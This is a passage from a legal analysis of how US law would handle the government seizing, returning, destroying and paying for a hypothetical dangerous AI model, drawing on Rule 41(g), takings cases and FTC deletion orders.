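A company also has no constitutional right to withhold documents because they might incriminate it. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Secretary subpoena documents and testimony, and would require the Secretary to consider a company's good faith and voluntary disclosures when setting a fine. The bill does not specify whether refusing a subpoena could help prove that an incident occurred.

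A refusal should not be enough by itself to prove the agency's case. In *Baxter v. Palmigiano* (1976), the Supreme Court let officials count a prisoner's silence against him in a disciplinary case, partly because they also had other evidence. A seizure law could likewise let a refusal add to the agency's other evidence but not substitute for it. The reason for the refusal matters too. If Northmere would not hand over Tern's weights but offered to let examiners test the model on Northmere's machines, fear of a leak would be a believable explanation. A refusal to produce the log of a single test would be much harder to explain.

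## Ending custody: return, destruction and remedies for wrongful seizure

If the agency cannot prove its case, it has to give Tern back, but it could return the drives and keep an exact copy. No American statute sets out what the government owes a developer when custody of a model ends. The table lists what a reasonable law would require.

| How custody ends | What the government should do | For whom |
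|---|---|---|
| The agency misses a deadline | Restore access and delete its own copies | Northmere, and the cloud company for any hardware |
| The court refuses to confirm the seizure | The same, and pay for the losses | Northmere |
| The danger passes | Return the model, perhaps with conditions | Northmere |
| The parties settle | Keep to terms that a judge has approved | Northmere, and anyone else whose data or machines officials hold |
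| A court orders forfeiture | Pay innocent co-owners and lenders their share | Anyone with a valid claim to the model |
| A court orders destruction | Wait for the appeals, then prove the deletion | Northmere and the court |

The danger might pass because Northmere retrains Tern until the model fails the grid test, or because grid operators repair the weaknesses Tern exploits. The agency may be slow to notice either change, so the law should require the agency to justify continued custody about once a month.

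Any settlement should require a judge's approval because the agency has more bargaining power than the company. A company losing $1.4 million a day might let the agency keep a permanent copy just to get back online. Forfeiture also needs a special rule, because the government normally sells forfeited property or gives it to an agency to use, and neither makes sense for a model that a court considers too dangerous for its own developer to keep.

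### Getting property back under Rule 41(g)

The main American rule on returning seized property is Federal Rule of Criminal Procedure 41(g), which Justia's *Rule 41* reproduces with its official notes. Anyone harmed by an unlawful seizure, or by the government's continued possession of lawfully seized property, can ask a federal court for its return. Under a 1989 note, the test is whether it is reasonable for the government to keep the property. It generally is if the government needs the property for an investigation or prosecution, but not if the government could return it and still protect its legitimate interests.

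Officials can often meet that test by giving back the originals and keeping a copy. This works well for invoices, but an agency that kept a copy of Tern would still have the whole model. The note accepts that judges may sometimes have to order officials to return or destroy every copy.

The rule would pose two other problems for Northmere. It belongs to criminal procedure, so it might not cover a seizure by a civil regulator. An owner must also file in the district where officers took the property, which for Tern means both Ohio and Oregon. In *United States v. Comprehensive Drug Testing, Inc.*, a dispute over baseball players' drug-test records, the owners had to file separate motions in California and Nevada. They won both. The California court ruled for them partly because the government had ignored procedures in its own warrant.

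Before anyone has filed criminal charges, many courts also consider four factors: whether officials showed "callous disregard" for the owner's rights, whether the owner needs the property, whether keeping it would cause irreparable harm, and whether the owner has another adequate legal remedy. Northmere could probably show need and irreparable harm. But officials who followed a court order in good faith would not have shown callous disregard, even if Tern turned out to be harmless. A seizure law should therefore make return automatic when custody ends.

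### Whether the owner can demand the copies

Judges have disagreed about whether an owner who still has a file can demand the government's copy. The US District Court for the Middle District of Pennsylvania refused such a request in *In the Matter of the Search of the Scranton Housing Authority* (2006). Agents had copied the hard drives and left the hardware behind, so the judge saw no harm to the owner. The investigation was still active, which also favoured the government.

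*Daniel Richman v. United States of America* (12 December 2025, published by FindLaw) is a much better ruling for developers. Richman, a law professor and friend of the former FBI director James Comey, let the FBI copy his computer in 2017 for a limited purpose. The FBI later got warrants to search that copy and his online accounts, and closed the investigation in 2021 without charging anyone. In September 2025, agents went through the files again without a warrant, looking for evidence against Comey.

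The government argued that Richman didn't really want any property back, since the government held only copies. Judge Colleen Kollar-Kotelly answered that an owner's rights include deciding who else may have access. She ordered the government to return every copy, but allowed it to leave one under seal with a federal court in Virginia. The government would need a warrant to open that copy. The Attorney General had three days to certify that the government had kept no others.

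Richman won because officials had misused the files. The judge thought the government could have kept them after the investigation closed if it had protected them properly. Northmere would have a weaker claim under this ruling if the agency had only kept its copy of Tern in secure storage.

In *Harbor Healthcare System, L.P. v. United States of America* (2021), the US Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit considered a seizure of 3.59 terabytes, nearly twice the size of Tern's weights. The government had kept a healthcare company's confidential communications with its lawyers for more than four years, including documents the government agreed were privileged. The court held that the company needed privacy, not access to the government's copies, and that only returning and destroying those copies could end the harm. Northmere could make the same argument about secrecy, though courts protect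 communications with lawyers more strongly than trade secrets.

### Test results and models made from the weights

An agency that has tested Tern will also have transcripts, reports and perhaps altered versions of the model. In a second opinion in Richman's case, *Daniel Richman v. United States of America* (2025), the US District Court for the District of Columbia explained that the government had to return printouts of his messages but not memoranda its staff had written about them. The agency could similarly keep its report on whether Tern broke into the replica grid. In the first opinion, the judge also refused to bar officials from using what they had learned from the files.

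A fine-tuned version of Tern is more like a printout of a seized file than a memorandum about it, because it contains slightly changed versions of Tern's original weights. A distilled imitation is harder to classify. It contains none of Tern's weights, so the agency could call it its own work, even though it might do most of what Tern does. The law should require the agency to delete any model it made, in whole or in part, from Tern or Tern's outputs.

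Someone also has to decide which files are reports and which are copies. The US District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2026), in a case brought by the Washington Post and one of its reporters, overruled the government's objections and let a magistrate judge review the seized documents. For Tern, the judge could ask the court's technical experts to help.

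### Proving that the copies are gone

An auditor can check whether the agency's records account for every known copy and data transfer, although nobody can prove that a hidden copy doesn't exist. Suppose the custody log shows that examiners made one working copy of Tern and three fine-tuned versions. The agency would have to account for all four, the copy that officers made on the first day, and any backups. If the log also shows that two terabytes of data left the test machine one night, the auditor would need an explanation.

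Destroying every copy of the encryption key is the quickest way to erase an encrypted drive. A senior official should then certify the deletion under penalty of perjury, and the auditor should be free to question the examiners. Northmere would check the hash of the returned file before deleting anything of its own.

A court order doesn't guarantee quick compliance. In Richman's case, the government filed two emergency motions in the week after the ruling and asked to lodge the spare copy with the Justice Department instead of the court. The judge refused, and her order of 27 December barred officials from opening or sharing the files without her permission, except to delete one document that the government considered classified (Kollar-Kotelly, 2025). According to *Richman v. United States* (Vandergriff, 2026), the case was still open in January so that the court could enforce the order and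 check compliance.

### What a three-month hold does

Even a perfect copy loses value in custody. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. At that rate, the cost after 90 days would be about 53 per cent of the original. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates a slower fall of between 5-fold and 10-fold a year, which would leave the cost at 57 to 67 per cent of the original after 90 days.

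Suppose officials return Tern unchanged after 90 days. Northmere has lost about $123 million in revenue. It has probably saved little, because it still had to pay its engineers and rent its servers. Competitors can now offer what Tern does for roughly half the old price. If Northmere matches them and sells as much as before, its revenue from Tern falls from $500 million a year to $266 million. If a fifth of its customers have also left for good, that revenue falls to $212 million.

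The price would have fallen without the seizure too, but Northmere would have spent those months making Tern cheaper or better. If it needs six months to catch up after the return, it loses another $144 million, for a total of $267 million. This estimate is rough, since lower prices usually attract more use, but it suggests that a law compensating only for revenue lost during the hold might cover less than half of the damage.

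Customers would have little reason to wait for Tern. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found the top four companies within 25 points of each other in March on a leaderboard where people vote for the better of two answers. At a gap of 25 points, voters prefer the stronger model only about 54 per cent of the time. The top score on Epoch AI's capability index has also risen by 14 points a year since late 2024, or about 3.5 points in 90 days. That is slightly less than the gap between OpenAI's o1 and o3, which came out four months apart.

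Courts often take longer than 90 days to decide motions for return. The judge in the Scranton case took about a year. Harbor Healthcare filed its motion in September 2018 and won its appeal in July 2021, and the case then went back to the lower court. After nearly three years, Tern would be worth almost nothing as a product, and open models would probably have matched its hacking ability long before then.

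### Returning a model with conditions

A judge who still had some concerns could return Tern with conditions. Rule 41(g) allows reasonable conditions, but only "to protect access to the property and its use in later proceedings". The judge could therefore order Northmere to preserve a copy as evidence, but probably could not use the rule to decide which customers Northmere serves. A seizure law would have to add that power.

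The court might allow only vetted security teams to use Tern at first, and require Northmere to log requests that involve industrial control systems. It could also forbid Northmere from publishing the weights. If officials had seized Tern because Northmere's security was weak, these limits on customers would do little to fix that, and the court should require better protection for the files instead.

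Conditions could become a permanent licensing requirement that Congress never voted for. Each condition should address a risk that the agency has proved, and expire after a few months unless the agency proves the risk again. If Northmere broke a condition, a freeze would usually be enough until the court could hear both sides.

### Destroying a model

The nearest precedent for destroying a model comes from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law. According to the law firm Mintz (2024), the FTC first used the remedy in 2019 against Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had illegally collected data from Facebook users. Cambridge Analytica had to delete any algorithms or equations that came "in whole or in part" from the data. In 2021, Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app, agreed to delete within 90 days the models it had built with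 improperly obtained user data. The FTC later obtained similar terms from WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, over children's data, and from the pharmacy chain Rite Aid over facial recognition.

Digiday's *Why the FTC is forcing tech firms to kill their algorithms* explains that a model is a product of its training data, so a company that deleted only the data would keep much of the benefit. That reasoning doesn't apply to Tern unless Northmere trained it on illegally obtained data. The FTC also never took the models, but required the companies to delete their own files. Because the companies settled or, like Cambridge Analytica, did not contest the case, no court had to decide how strong the evidence for deletion must be.

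The FTC now seems less keen on deletion as a remedy. Hughes and Whitford (2026), in *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies*, quote Commissioner Mark Meador as saying that people see such deletions as "the more extreme measures". In another AI case, the FTC cancelled a 2024 order against Rytr, which sells an AI writing tool, as Hogan Lovells describes in *In rare move, FTC sets aside Rytr Order for burdening AI innovation*. This restored Rytr's freedom to offer a service, but it would not have brought back a model if Rytr had deleted its only copy.

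Destruction should therefore require clear and convincing evidence, even if a lower standard is enough for custody, and it should wait until all appeals are over. Someone might steal a dangerous model while it is in storage. If the chance of theft is 1 per cent a year and a thief would do $10 billion of damage, waiting six months for an appeal has an expected cost of $50 million. If Tern's business is worth $5 billion, waiting is worthwhile as long as Northmere has more than a 1 per cent chance of winning. Even if delay has cut that value to $500 million, any chance of more than 10 per cent is enough.

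The government may need the file too. In a fraud case, a trial judge ordered the government to destroy seized business records instead of returning them, because the owners already had copies and the records included personal details that one owner had used in the fraud. Counsel Stack's *Carpenter v. Allen* reports that a federal appeals court overturned the order because the government still needed the records to defend the conviction. In a lawsuit over Tern, both sides might want to repeat the tests, so one sealed copy should be kept until it ends.

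### Paying for a wrongful seizure

Rule 41(g) gets property back but does not provide damages. Appeals courts have generally held that a judge cannot use it to award money even when the government has lost or destroyed the property. Northmere would need another law, because nobody can sue the United States for damages unless Congress has consented. (The Constitution may separately require payment if custody counts as a taking.)

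The Federal Tort Claims Act gives that consent for many wrongs by federal employees, but it excludes claims over the detention of property by customs and other law enforcement officers. In *Ali v. Federal Bureau of Prisons* (2008), the Supreme Court held, five to four, that the exclusion covers law enforcement officers of every kind. The decision stopped a prisoner from suing over belongings that went missing during a transfer.

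Congress narrowed the exception in 2000. Owners can now claim for "injury or loss" of property seized for civil forfeiture, provided they did not lose it in the forfeiture case and were not convicted of the crime behind it. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Oregon, held in *Foster v. United States* (2008) that the change allows such claims only if forfeiture was the sole purpose of the seizure. The exception would therefore still protect an agency that took Tern to test it. A court might also decide that a file returned intact has suffered no injury, even if its market value has fallen sharply.

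If the officials were regulators rather than law enforcement officers, the exception for detained goods might not apply. But the Act also excludes claims based on discretionary policy decisions, and a decision to seize a model would probably count as one.

Suing the officials personally is even less promising, and no official could pay $267 million anyway. In *Bivens* (1971), the Supreme Court let a man sue federal agents over an unconstitutional search, but in *Egbert v. Boule* (2022) it said that courts should almost never extend such suits to new situations. Officials also have qualified immunity unless they break clearly established law, and no court has yet ruled on a seizure of model weights. A president who ordered the seizure would be absolutely immune from damages for official acts.

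Legal fees are easier to recover in some cases. An owner who substantially wins a civil forfeiture case can recover reasonable fees from the government. But a federal appeals court held in 2016 that a restaurant owner in Iowa could not recover them, because prosecutors had dropped the case before judgment and could have refiled it. The agency could do the same, dropping its case and returning Tern just before it expected to lose. Outside forfeiture, the Equal Access to Justice Act covers fees when the government's position was not substantially justified, but it excludes companies worth more than $7 million or with more than 500 employees.

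Congress could avoid most of these problems with statutory damages, amounts that a law fixes in advance. Existing amounts are far too small. People can recover at least $10,000 from the United States for wilful violations of federal wiretap law, but Tern brings in that much revenue in about ten minutes. A seizure law could set a daily payment equal to the developer's average daily revenue over the previous three months, and let the developer claim any further losses it can prove, as victims of wrongful trade secret seizures can.

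The government should owe this money even if officials acted reasonably, because the public benefits from precautionary seizures and Northmere should not have to pay for them alone. Congress could pay it from general funds instead of the agency's budget, so that a large bill is less likely to deter officials from seizing a dangerous model. The $267 million is also less than 3 per cent of the damage from a $10 billion attack. A developer that caused the mistake should get less. If Northmere had refused to produce the log that would have cleared Tern on the first weekend, it should not be able to charge the government for the next three months.

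## Property rights: when a seizure must be paid for

Congress has not promised developers any such payment, so Northmere might have to rely on the Constitution. Under the Takings Clause of the Fifth Amendment, the government may take private property for public use only if it pays "just compensation". Northmere would have to show that Tern's weights are property and that officials took them. The government would then argue that a public-safety exception applies. No court has ruled on these questions for an AI model.

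### Whether weights are property

The drives that hold Tern are ordinary property, but they are worth very little without the weights stored on them. Northmere's best claim to the weights is as a trade secret. The usual definition of a trade secret includes any compilation of information that a business uses and that gives it an advantage over competitors who don't have it. Tern qualifies as long as Northmere keeps the weights secret. Having thirty keyholders and a rented site does not destroy secrecy if everyone involved has a duty of confidentiality. A developer that publishes its weights loses the trade secret and most of its claim to compensation.

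Copyright is more doubtful. American law protects only works with a human author, as the D.C. Circuit confirmed in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), a case about a computer-generated picture. Northmere's engineers wrote the training code and chose the data, but an automatic process set Tern's trillion weights. Copyright might not add much anyway. The copyright law blog Copyhype points out that a government that takes a digital copy of a work does not acquire the owner's exclusive rights. The agency could therefore hold the weights while Northmere still owned any copyright in them.

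If neither kind of right applied, Northmere would have only its possession of a file, and a court might not treat that as property separate from the drive.

There is also a political argument that the companies have a poor claim to their models. Senator Sanders has said that AI is built on humanity's collective intelligence, mostly without permission or payment. He has used this to justify a plan that Reason (2026) calls an expropriation in breach of the Takings Clause. If Northmere trained Tern on books without permission, the writers may have a good claim against Northmere, but it is hard to see how that would make the weights the government's property.

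### Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto

In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held for the first time that the Takings Clause protects trade secrets. A company that wants to sell a pesticide must register it with the Environmental Protection Agency and submit research on its safety. Monsanto had spent more than $23.6 million on such research and guarded it closely. In 1978 Congress let the agency use one company's data to judge a competitor's application, after ten years of exclusive use. For the next five years, the competitor had to offer to pay the company that had submitted the data. The agency could also release much of the health and safety data to the public. Monsanto sued, and a district judge blocked these provisions because they took property without compensation.

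The Supreme Court agreed that the data could be property. The Constitution does not create property rights, so the Court looked to the law of Missouri, which recognised trade secrets as property. The Court noted that an owner can sell a trade secret or put it in a trust, and that a bankrupt company's secrets pass to its trustee. The right to exclude others is central to this kind of property, so an owner loses the property once others are allowed to use the secret, even if the information is still useful to the owner.

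The Court listed three factors for deciding whether the agency's use of the data was a taking: the character of the government's action, its economic impact, and its interference with "reasonable investment-backed expectations". The last factor decided the case, because the law's guarantees had changed over time.

| When Monsanto submitted the data | What the law then promised | Result |
|---|---|---|
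| Before 22 October 1972 | Nothing specific about pesticide data | No taking |
| 22 October 1972 to 30 September 1978 | No disclosure of trade secrets, and no use of them for competitors | A taking, unless the statute's own payments covered the loss |
| From 1 October 1978 | Only the limited protection in the new law | No taking |

Justice O'Connor disagreed about the earliest data. Federal employees already faced criminal penalties for disclosing trade secrets, and she thought this gave Monsanto at least as good a reason to expect secrecy as the 1972 law did. The majority replied that this general criminal law was not a promise of secrecy, particularly to an industry that the government had long regulated.

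The Monsanto case could help the government avoid paying for future models. If Congress passed S. 2938, which would require developers to hand over weights on request, a company that later trained and sold a model would know the terms, as Monsanto did after 1978. The government's position would be stronger still if the law also defined a developer's entitlement in advance, as Mark and Scher advise.

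But Monsanto submitted its data voluntarily, in return for permission to sell a hazardous product. In a 2015 case about raisins, the Court refused to treat selling food as a similar government benefit, noting that raisins are not dangerous pesticides. A model that can break into a power grid is more like a pesticide in this respect, though even danger may not be enough. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), the federal appeals court in Boston blocked a Massachusetts law that would have let the state publish the secret ingredients of cigarettes, a dangerous and heavily regulated product. A seizure is also involuntary, unlike Monsanto's submission. If officials take a copy, Northmere should still ask for a written promise of confidentiality, because an explicit promise protected Monsanto's data from the middle period.

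### When the government takes something physical

The rule is much stricter when the government takes physical property. In *Loretto v. Teleprompter Manhattan CATV Corp.* (1982), New York law required a landlord to let a cable company put wires and two small boxes on her building. The Supreme Court held that a permanent physical occupation is always a taking, however small it is and however useful to the public.

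In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture*, the Supreme Court applied this strict rule to movable goods. To keep raisin prices up, the government required farmers to set aside part of their crop, 47 per cent in one year, without paying for it. The Hornes refused, and the government fined them. A lower court thought personal property deserved less protection than land, and noted that the farmers kept an interest in any profit from the raisins. The Supreme Court rejected both arguments. In *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), it extended the rule to a California regulation that let union organisers onto farms for up to three hours a day, 120 days a year.

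Officers who carried off Northmere's servers would clearly be taking physical property, but it is less clear that the strict rule covers a copy sent over a cable. Northmere would argue that *Cedar Point* protects the right to exclude, and that a trade secret consists of that right. It could add that *Horne* quoted an 1881 statement that the government cannot use a patented invention without paying. Echeverria and Blumm, in their paper *Horne v. Department of Agriculture*, think the decision raises important questions about other personal property, including patents, and Feldman (2023), in *Patents as Property for the Takings*, describes similar uncertainty over patent reform. The government would answer that nothing physical changes hands when officials copy a file, and that the Court used the flexible three-factor test in *Monsanto*. The government probably has the better argument, since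 *Monsanto* is the only one of these cases about secret information.

### A copy, a lock-out and a disclosure

Suppose the agency copies Northmere's model, Tern, tests it on isolated machines and deletes the copy a month later. Northmere no longer had exclusive possession of the model, but it hasn't lost any customers. Even if a court called this a taking, the government might owe nothing. In *Brown v. Legal Foundation of Washington* (2003), the Supreme Court held that the government owes no compensation when a taking causes the owner no financial loss. The government would owe more if officials kept the copy and used it for their own work, because Northmere would lose at least the fees it could have charged them.

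If officials hold the only usable copies of Tern, Northmere can argue that they have taken physical possession of its business. Its claim is much weaker if they only order it to stop running Tern. During the Second World War, the government closed non-essential gold mines so that the miners would find other work. In *United States v. Central Eureka Mining Co.* (1958), the Supreme Court held that this was not a taking, because the government had not occupied or used the mines. In 2002 the Court also held that a 32-month ban on building near Lake Tahoe was not automatically a taking. Tern's customers would face the same outage under a shutdown order as under custody, but the government would probably have to pay only for custody, which gives an agency concerned about cost a reason to choose the shutdown order.

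If the agency published Tern's weights, it would destroy the trade secret. Northmere could still run Tern, but under *Monsanto* this would not reduce its loss, because the value of a secret is the advantage it gives over competitors. If the weights were instead stolen from the agency's store, Northmere would have to show that a break-in was more or less bound to happen, because courts generally find a taking only if the government intended the loss or if the loss was a predictable result of what it authorised.

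### The exceptions a government would plead

**Police power and nuisance.** The police power is a government's general power to protect public health and safety. In *Miller v. Schoene* (1928), Virginia ordered landowners to cut down red cedars that carried a disease fatal to nearby apple trees. The owners could keep the wood but received nothing for the loss of the living trees. The Supreme Court allowed this because the state had to let one kind of tree die, and apples mattered far more to the economy. A related rule denies payment to an owner whose use of property was already a nuisance, meaning an unreasonable interference with other people. A model that is attacking a power grid would probably be a nuisance. Stored weights that could be used for such an attack are more like stored explosives, which courts have sometimes treated as a nuisance, depending on where they are and how well the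 owner guards them.

**Necessity.** In *United States v. Caltex* (1952), the Supreme Court held that the government did not have to pay for oil companies' terminals in Manila that the army had blown up as Japanese troops approached. The government had paid for the fuel and vehicles that the army used or destroyed. An older line of cases lets firefighters destroy a building to stop a fire from spreading.

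**Forfeiture.** In *Bennis v. Michigan* (1996), the Supreme Court ruled five to four that Michigan did not have to pay Tina Bennis for her half of a car it took because her husband, the joint owner, had used it to meet a prostitute. The Court reasoned that the state had acquired the car lawfully under a power other than eminent domain. This exception to the duty to pay requires a forfeiture statute and an offence. Federal law now protects many innocent owners, so if Northmere knew nothing of Tern's abilities, it would be in a better position than Bennis was.

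**Evidence.** In *AmeriSource Corp. v. United States* (2008), federal agents seized about $150,000 worth of prescription drugs as evidence against a pharmacy. The drugs still belonged to the wholesaler, which was not accused of anything. The government kept them until they had expired and were worthless. The Federal Circuit, the appeals court that hears most takings claims against the United States, held that the government owed the wholesaler nothing because it had acted under the police power. A model also loses its value while officials hold it, so this is probably the worst precedent for Northmere.

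### The dispute over police damage

The Supreme Court has never decided how far the police power excuses the government from paying, and recent cases about damaged homes have raised the question. In July 2020 an armed kidnapper hid in Vicki Baker's house in McKinney, Texas. Police fired dozens of tear gas grenades into the house, blew open the doors and flattened the fence, causing about $50,000 of damage. Baker had done nothing wrong, and her insurer refused to pay. A jury awarded her nearly $60,000. In 2023 the Fifth Circuit reversed, holding that the Takings Clause does not require payment when officers' damage to property was "objectively necessary" to prevent imminent harm to people in an active emergency.

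The Supreme Court declined to hear her appeal. In *Baker v. City of McKinney* (2024), Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Gorsuch, wrote that the city would undoubtedly have had to pay if it had razed the house to build a park. She distinguished the wartime and fire cases, where the property would have been lost anyway, from the destruction of Baker's home, which was "necessary, but not inevitable". Baker later won the same sum under the Texas Constitution, and by May 2026 she was due to be paid, according to Reason's *A SWAT Team Destroyed an Innocent Woman's Home* (2026). Northmere could not use that route because a state constitution does not bind a federal agency.

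The Court declined to hear three more cases on 19 October 2026, according to its *Order List* (2026). One closely resembles a mistaken seizure of a model. Police in South Bend, Indiana, fired 30 tear gas canisters into Amy Hadley's home because they wrongly believed that a fugitive, who had never been there, had used her internet connection. Reason's *Police destroyed their homes and businesses* (2026) estimates her losses at $16,000 or more, and insurance covered only part of them. The other cases concerned a Los Angeles print shop that police wrecked and cars that Chicago seized over parking tickets. Sotomayor, again with Gorsuch, had "serious concerns" about the Chicago decision but thought the lower courts should consider the problem further.

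Those courts are divided. In their brief in *Hadley v. City of South Bend* (2026), Hadley's lawyers count three federal appeals courts, including the Federal Circuit, that exempt the police power generally from compensation, and two that exempt only necessary acts. The Fourth Circuit has held that the police power is not automatically exempt. Lexipol, a company that advises police forces, reports that the Ninth Circuit asked in the Los Angeles case whether officers had acted "in the necessary and reasonable defense of public safety". The Pacific Legal Foundation, a property rights group, takes the narrowest view. In *When the police break and enter, who do you call for help?*, it would limit the exception to uncontained city fires and wartime demolition.

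### The best exception for a dangerous model

The necessity exception fits a dangerous model best because it depends on how urgent the danger is. If Tern were attacking a grid on a Friday evening, few judges would make the public pay for the hours officials spent stopping it. But the exception becomes harder to defend once officials have locked the files. By the following week the emergency would be over, and a 90-day hold for testing would look more like an investigation. The Federal Circuit has also insisted on a real emergency. In *TrinCo Investment Co. v. United States* (2013), the Forest Service had deliberately burned a company's timber while fighting a wildfire, and the court refused to dismiss the company's claim without evidence that the danger had been imminent and the burning necessary.

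The government's lawyers would therefore probably rely on *AmeriSource*, which has no such time limit and binds the court where Northmere would have to sue. But the decision is hard to reconcile with the Supreme Court's cases. The EPA was also protecting public safety when it regulated pesticides, yet the Court held that its use of Monsanto's secrets could be a taking. In the same opinion, the Court described "public use" as "coterminous with the scope of a sovereign's police powers", so an exercise of the police power can also be a taking. If the Supreme Court hears one of these cases, it may narrow or overrule *AmeriSource*.

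Every exception is weakest when the government uses the model. The government paid for the fuel it used but did not have to pay for the terminals the army blew up. Merrill argues in *The Meaning of "Taken for Public Use"* that judges should focus less on historical exceptions and more on whether the government has taken the property "for public use", as the clause requires. Under that approach, an agency that locked Tern away would have a much better defence than one that ran it on military networks.

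### How Northmere would claim

The Tucker Act lets owners sue the United States for compensation. Claims above $10,000 go to the Court of Federal Claims in Washington, where a judge decides without a jury, and appeals go to the Federal Circuit. The owner has six years to file. The Constitution does not require payment in advance, so Northmere normally could not use the Takings Clause to stop a lawful seizure. For this reason, the Supreme Court lifted the order that had protected Monsanto's data.

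Two rules could delay or defeat Northmere's claim for compensation. The Court of Federal Claims cannot hear a case while an earlier suit against the government over the same facts is pending in another court. If Northmere first asked a district court to return Tern, it might have to finish that case before claiming any money. The claim can also succeed only if the officials had authority to act. An official who makes a legal mistake while doing an authorised job can still commit a taking. But if a president seized Tern with no authority at all, Northmere might get its model back but no compensation.

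If a seizure law provided its own compensation, Northmere would probably have to claim that first and sue only for any shortfall, as the Court required of Monsanto. Under the Communications Act of 1934, an owner who rejects the government's figure gets 75 per cent of it and can sue for more. A similar rule would give Northmere some money while it sued for the rest.

### Paying for a temporary seizure

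When the government returns property it has seized, it usually owes a fair rent for the time it held the property. In two cases about wartime seizures, the Supreme Court required it to pay more. In *Kimball Laundry Co. v. United States* (1949), the army had taken over a laundry in Omaha for more than three years to wash soldiers' clothes, and the owner could not serve its regular customers. The Court held, five to four, that the government also had to pay for any loss in the value of the customer base. In *United States v. Pewee Coal Co.* (1951), the government had seized a coal mine for five months to prevent a strike. The managers stayed in charge and the seizure was largely symbolic, but the Court still held that it was a taking and that the government had to cover the losses caused by a wage increase it had ordered.

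Northmere would use *Kimball* to claim compensation for customers who left during the hold. The government would cite *Mitchell v. United States* (1925), in which the army bought land that a family needed for its corn-canning business. The Court denied compensation for the ruined business because the army had taken only the land. If an agency took Tern's weights but left Northmere's offices, staff and customer contracts alone, a court could follow either case. Northmere's best answer is that, unlike a canner who can in principle buy another field, it cannot replace Tern on the open market.

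A fair rent for a 90-day hold might roughly match the $123 million in revenue lost during the hold, but not the $144 million lost afterwards. The government would blame much of that later loss on competitors' price cuts.

### Three ways to value Tern

If the government never returned Tern, a court would have to price the whole model. The usual measure is fair market value, the price a willing buyer would pay a willing seller. The Supreme Court confirmed in *Pung v. Isabella County* (2026) that this is the default for eminent domain, but that courts can use other measures when market value is too hard to determine. Developers rarely sell a leading model's weights on their own, so Tern's market value may be too hard to determine.

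**Training cost.** Training Tern took about 10^26 operations. A chip that performs 400 trillion operations a second would need about 71 million hours. At an assumed $2 per chip-hour, the final run cost $142 million. Failed experiments, data and salaries might bring the total to $400 million.

**Lost income.** Suppose Tern would have brought in $500 million in revenue in its next year, $250 million the year after and nothing more. If running it would have cost 40 per cent of that revenue, Northmere has lost the remaining $450 million.

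At market price, investors might pay ten times annual revenue, or $5 billion, for the whole business, but a competitor would pay much less for the weights alone. If open models would match Tern within six months, the weights would give the buyer a six-month lead, worth about $150 million in income after running costs.

| Method | What it counts | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Training cost | The final run | $142 million |
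| Training cost | All research and development | $400 million |
| Lost income | Two years of income from Tern | $450 million |
| Market price | The weights alone | $150 million |
| Market price | The whole business | $5 billion |

The highest figure is 35 times the lowest. The cost of the final run is a poor guide, because a useless model can cost as much to train as a good one. The $5 billion figure is too high if Northmere keeps its engineers, code and data, because buyers would be paying partly for the models that come after Tern. A court would probably award between $150 million and $450 million, depending on how quickly it thought competitors would catch up.

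*Pung* may help the government argue for paying less compensation. A Michigan county sold a family's home for $76,008 to collect a tax debt of about $2,200, though it had assessed the home at $194,400. The Court held that the family could claim only what remained of the sale price after the debt, partly because owners can usually avoid a tax sale. An agency could likewise argue that Northmere would have avoided the seizure by producing its test log. Somin (2026) objects in *Supreme Court Issues Terrible Takings Decision in Pung v. Isabella County* that compensation should depend on what the owner lost, not on what the government gained. But the ruling relies heavily on the long history of tax sales, and the seizure of AI models has no comparable history.

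### A model that nobody may lawfully use

The government could also argue that a dangerous model is worth nothing because no law-abiding buyer could use it. Courts ignore what illegal buyers would pay, so Northmere could not point to the price a foreign intelligence service might offer. But courts also ignore any fall in value caused by the threat of the taking, so an agency could not pay less for Tern by announcing the seizure in advance and driving down the price.

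A general ban that came first would give the government a stronger defense against having to pay. The Supreme Court suggested in *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992) that owners of goods should expect that new regulation might make their property worthless. If the Sanders-Casar ban became law and Northmere had to delete Tern, the government would cite that passage, and Northmere would reply that *Horne* does not let officials take the goods for themselves. The closest recent example is the federal ban on bump stocks, devices that make a rifle fire faster. From 2019, owners had to destroy them or hand them in, without payment. The Federal Circuit rejected a takings claim in *McCutchen v. United States* (2021) because federal law had restricted machine guns for decades and the government had classed bump stocks as machine guns, a classification the Supreme Court later rejected.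 No similar long-standing restriction covers AI models, so a new ban on existing ones would be harder to defend without compensation.

An object can be assigned a value even if it is illegal to sell. Robert Rauschenberg's artwork *Canyon* includes a stuffed bald eagle, which made it illegal to sell. When its owner died, her heirs' appraisers valued it at zero, while the tax authorities valued it at $65 million. The two sides settled in 2012, and the work went to a museum. That dispute was about tax, but a court valuing Tern would face the same problem.

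For most models the ban would be partial, which makes the valuation easier. Suppose Northmere could remove Tern's hacking ability for $20 million and customers would then pay 10 per cent less for the model. Based on the lost-income figure, a lawful version would bring in $405 million, so Tern as it stands is worth $385 million after subtracting the cost of removal. Courts often value polluted land the same way, by subtracting the cost of cleaning it up. If nobody could remove the ability reliably, that cost would have no limit and the government's figure of zero would be much more convincing.

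## Limits on searches and on interference with speech

Compensation would not by itself make the seizure of Tern lawful. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects people and companies against unreasonable searches and seizures, so it limits how officials obtain files, whatever the files contain. The First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech, matters if weights count as speech, if officials also take other expressive material, or if the seizure punishes Northmere for its opinions.

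### Warrants for digital files

A judge can issue a search warrant only if a sworn statement shows probable cause. The warrant must also specify where officers may search and what they may take. In federal criminal cases, Rule 41 of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure lets officers copy digital material first and review it later:

1. The judge issues a warrant for storage devices or for the information on them.
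2. Officers have up to 14 days to take the devices or copy them on site.
3. The owner gets an inventory, which may list only the devices and not the files.
4. Examiners search the copy for whatever the warrant covers. The rule sets no deadline for this stage, although a judge can add one.

This procedure suits an office computer, where a few incriminating emails may be mixed in with thousands of innocent ones. Officers don't need to sort through files to find Tern's weights, because they know which file they want. The checkpoints are harder, since copying all 1,400 terabytes in Oregon would take about 13 of the 14 days.

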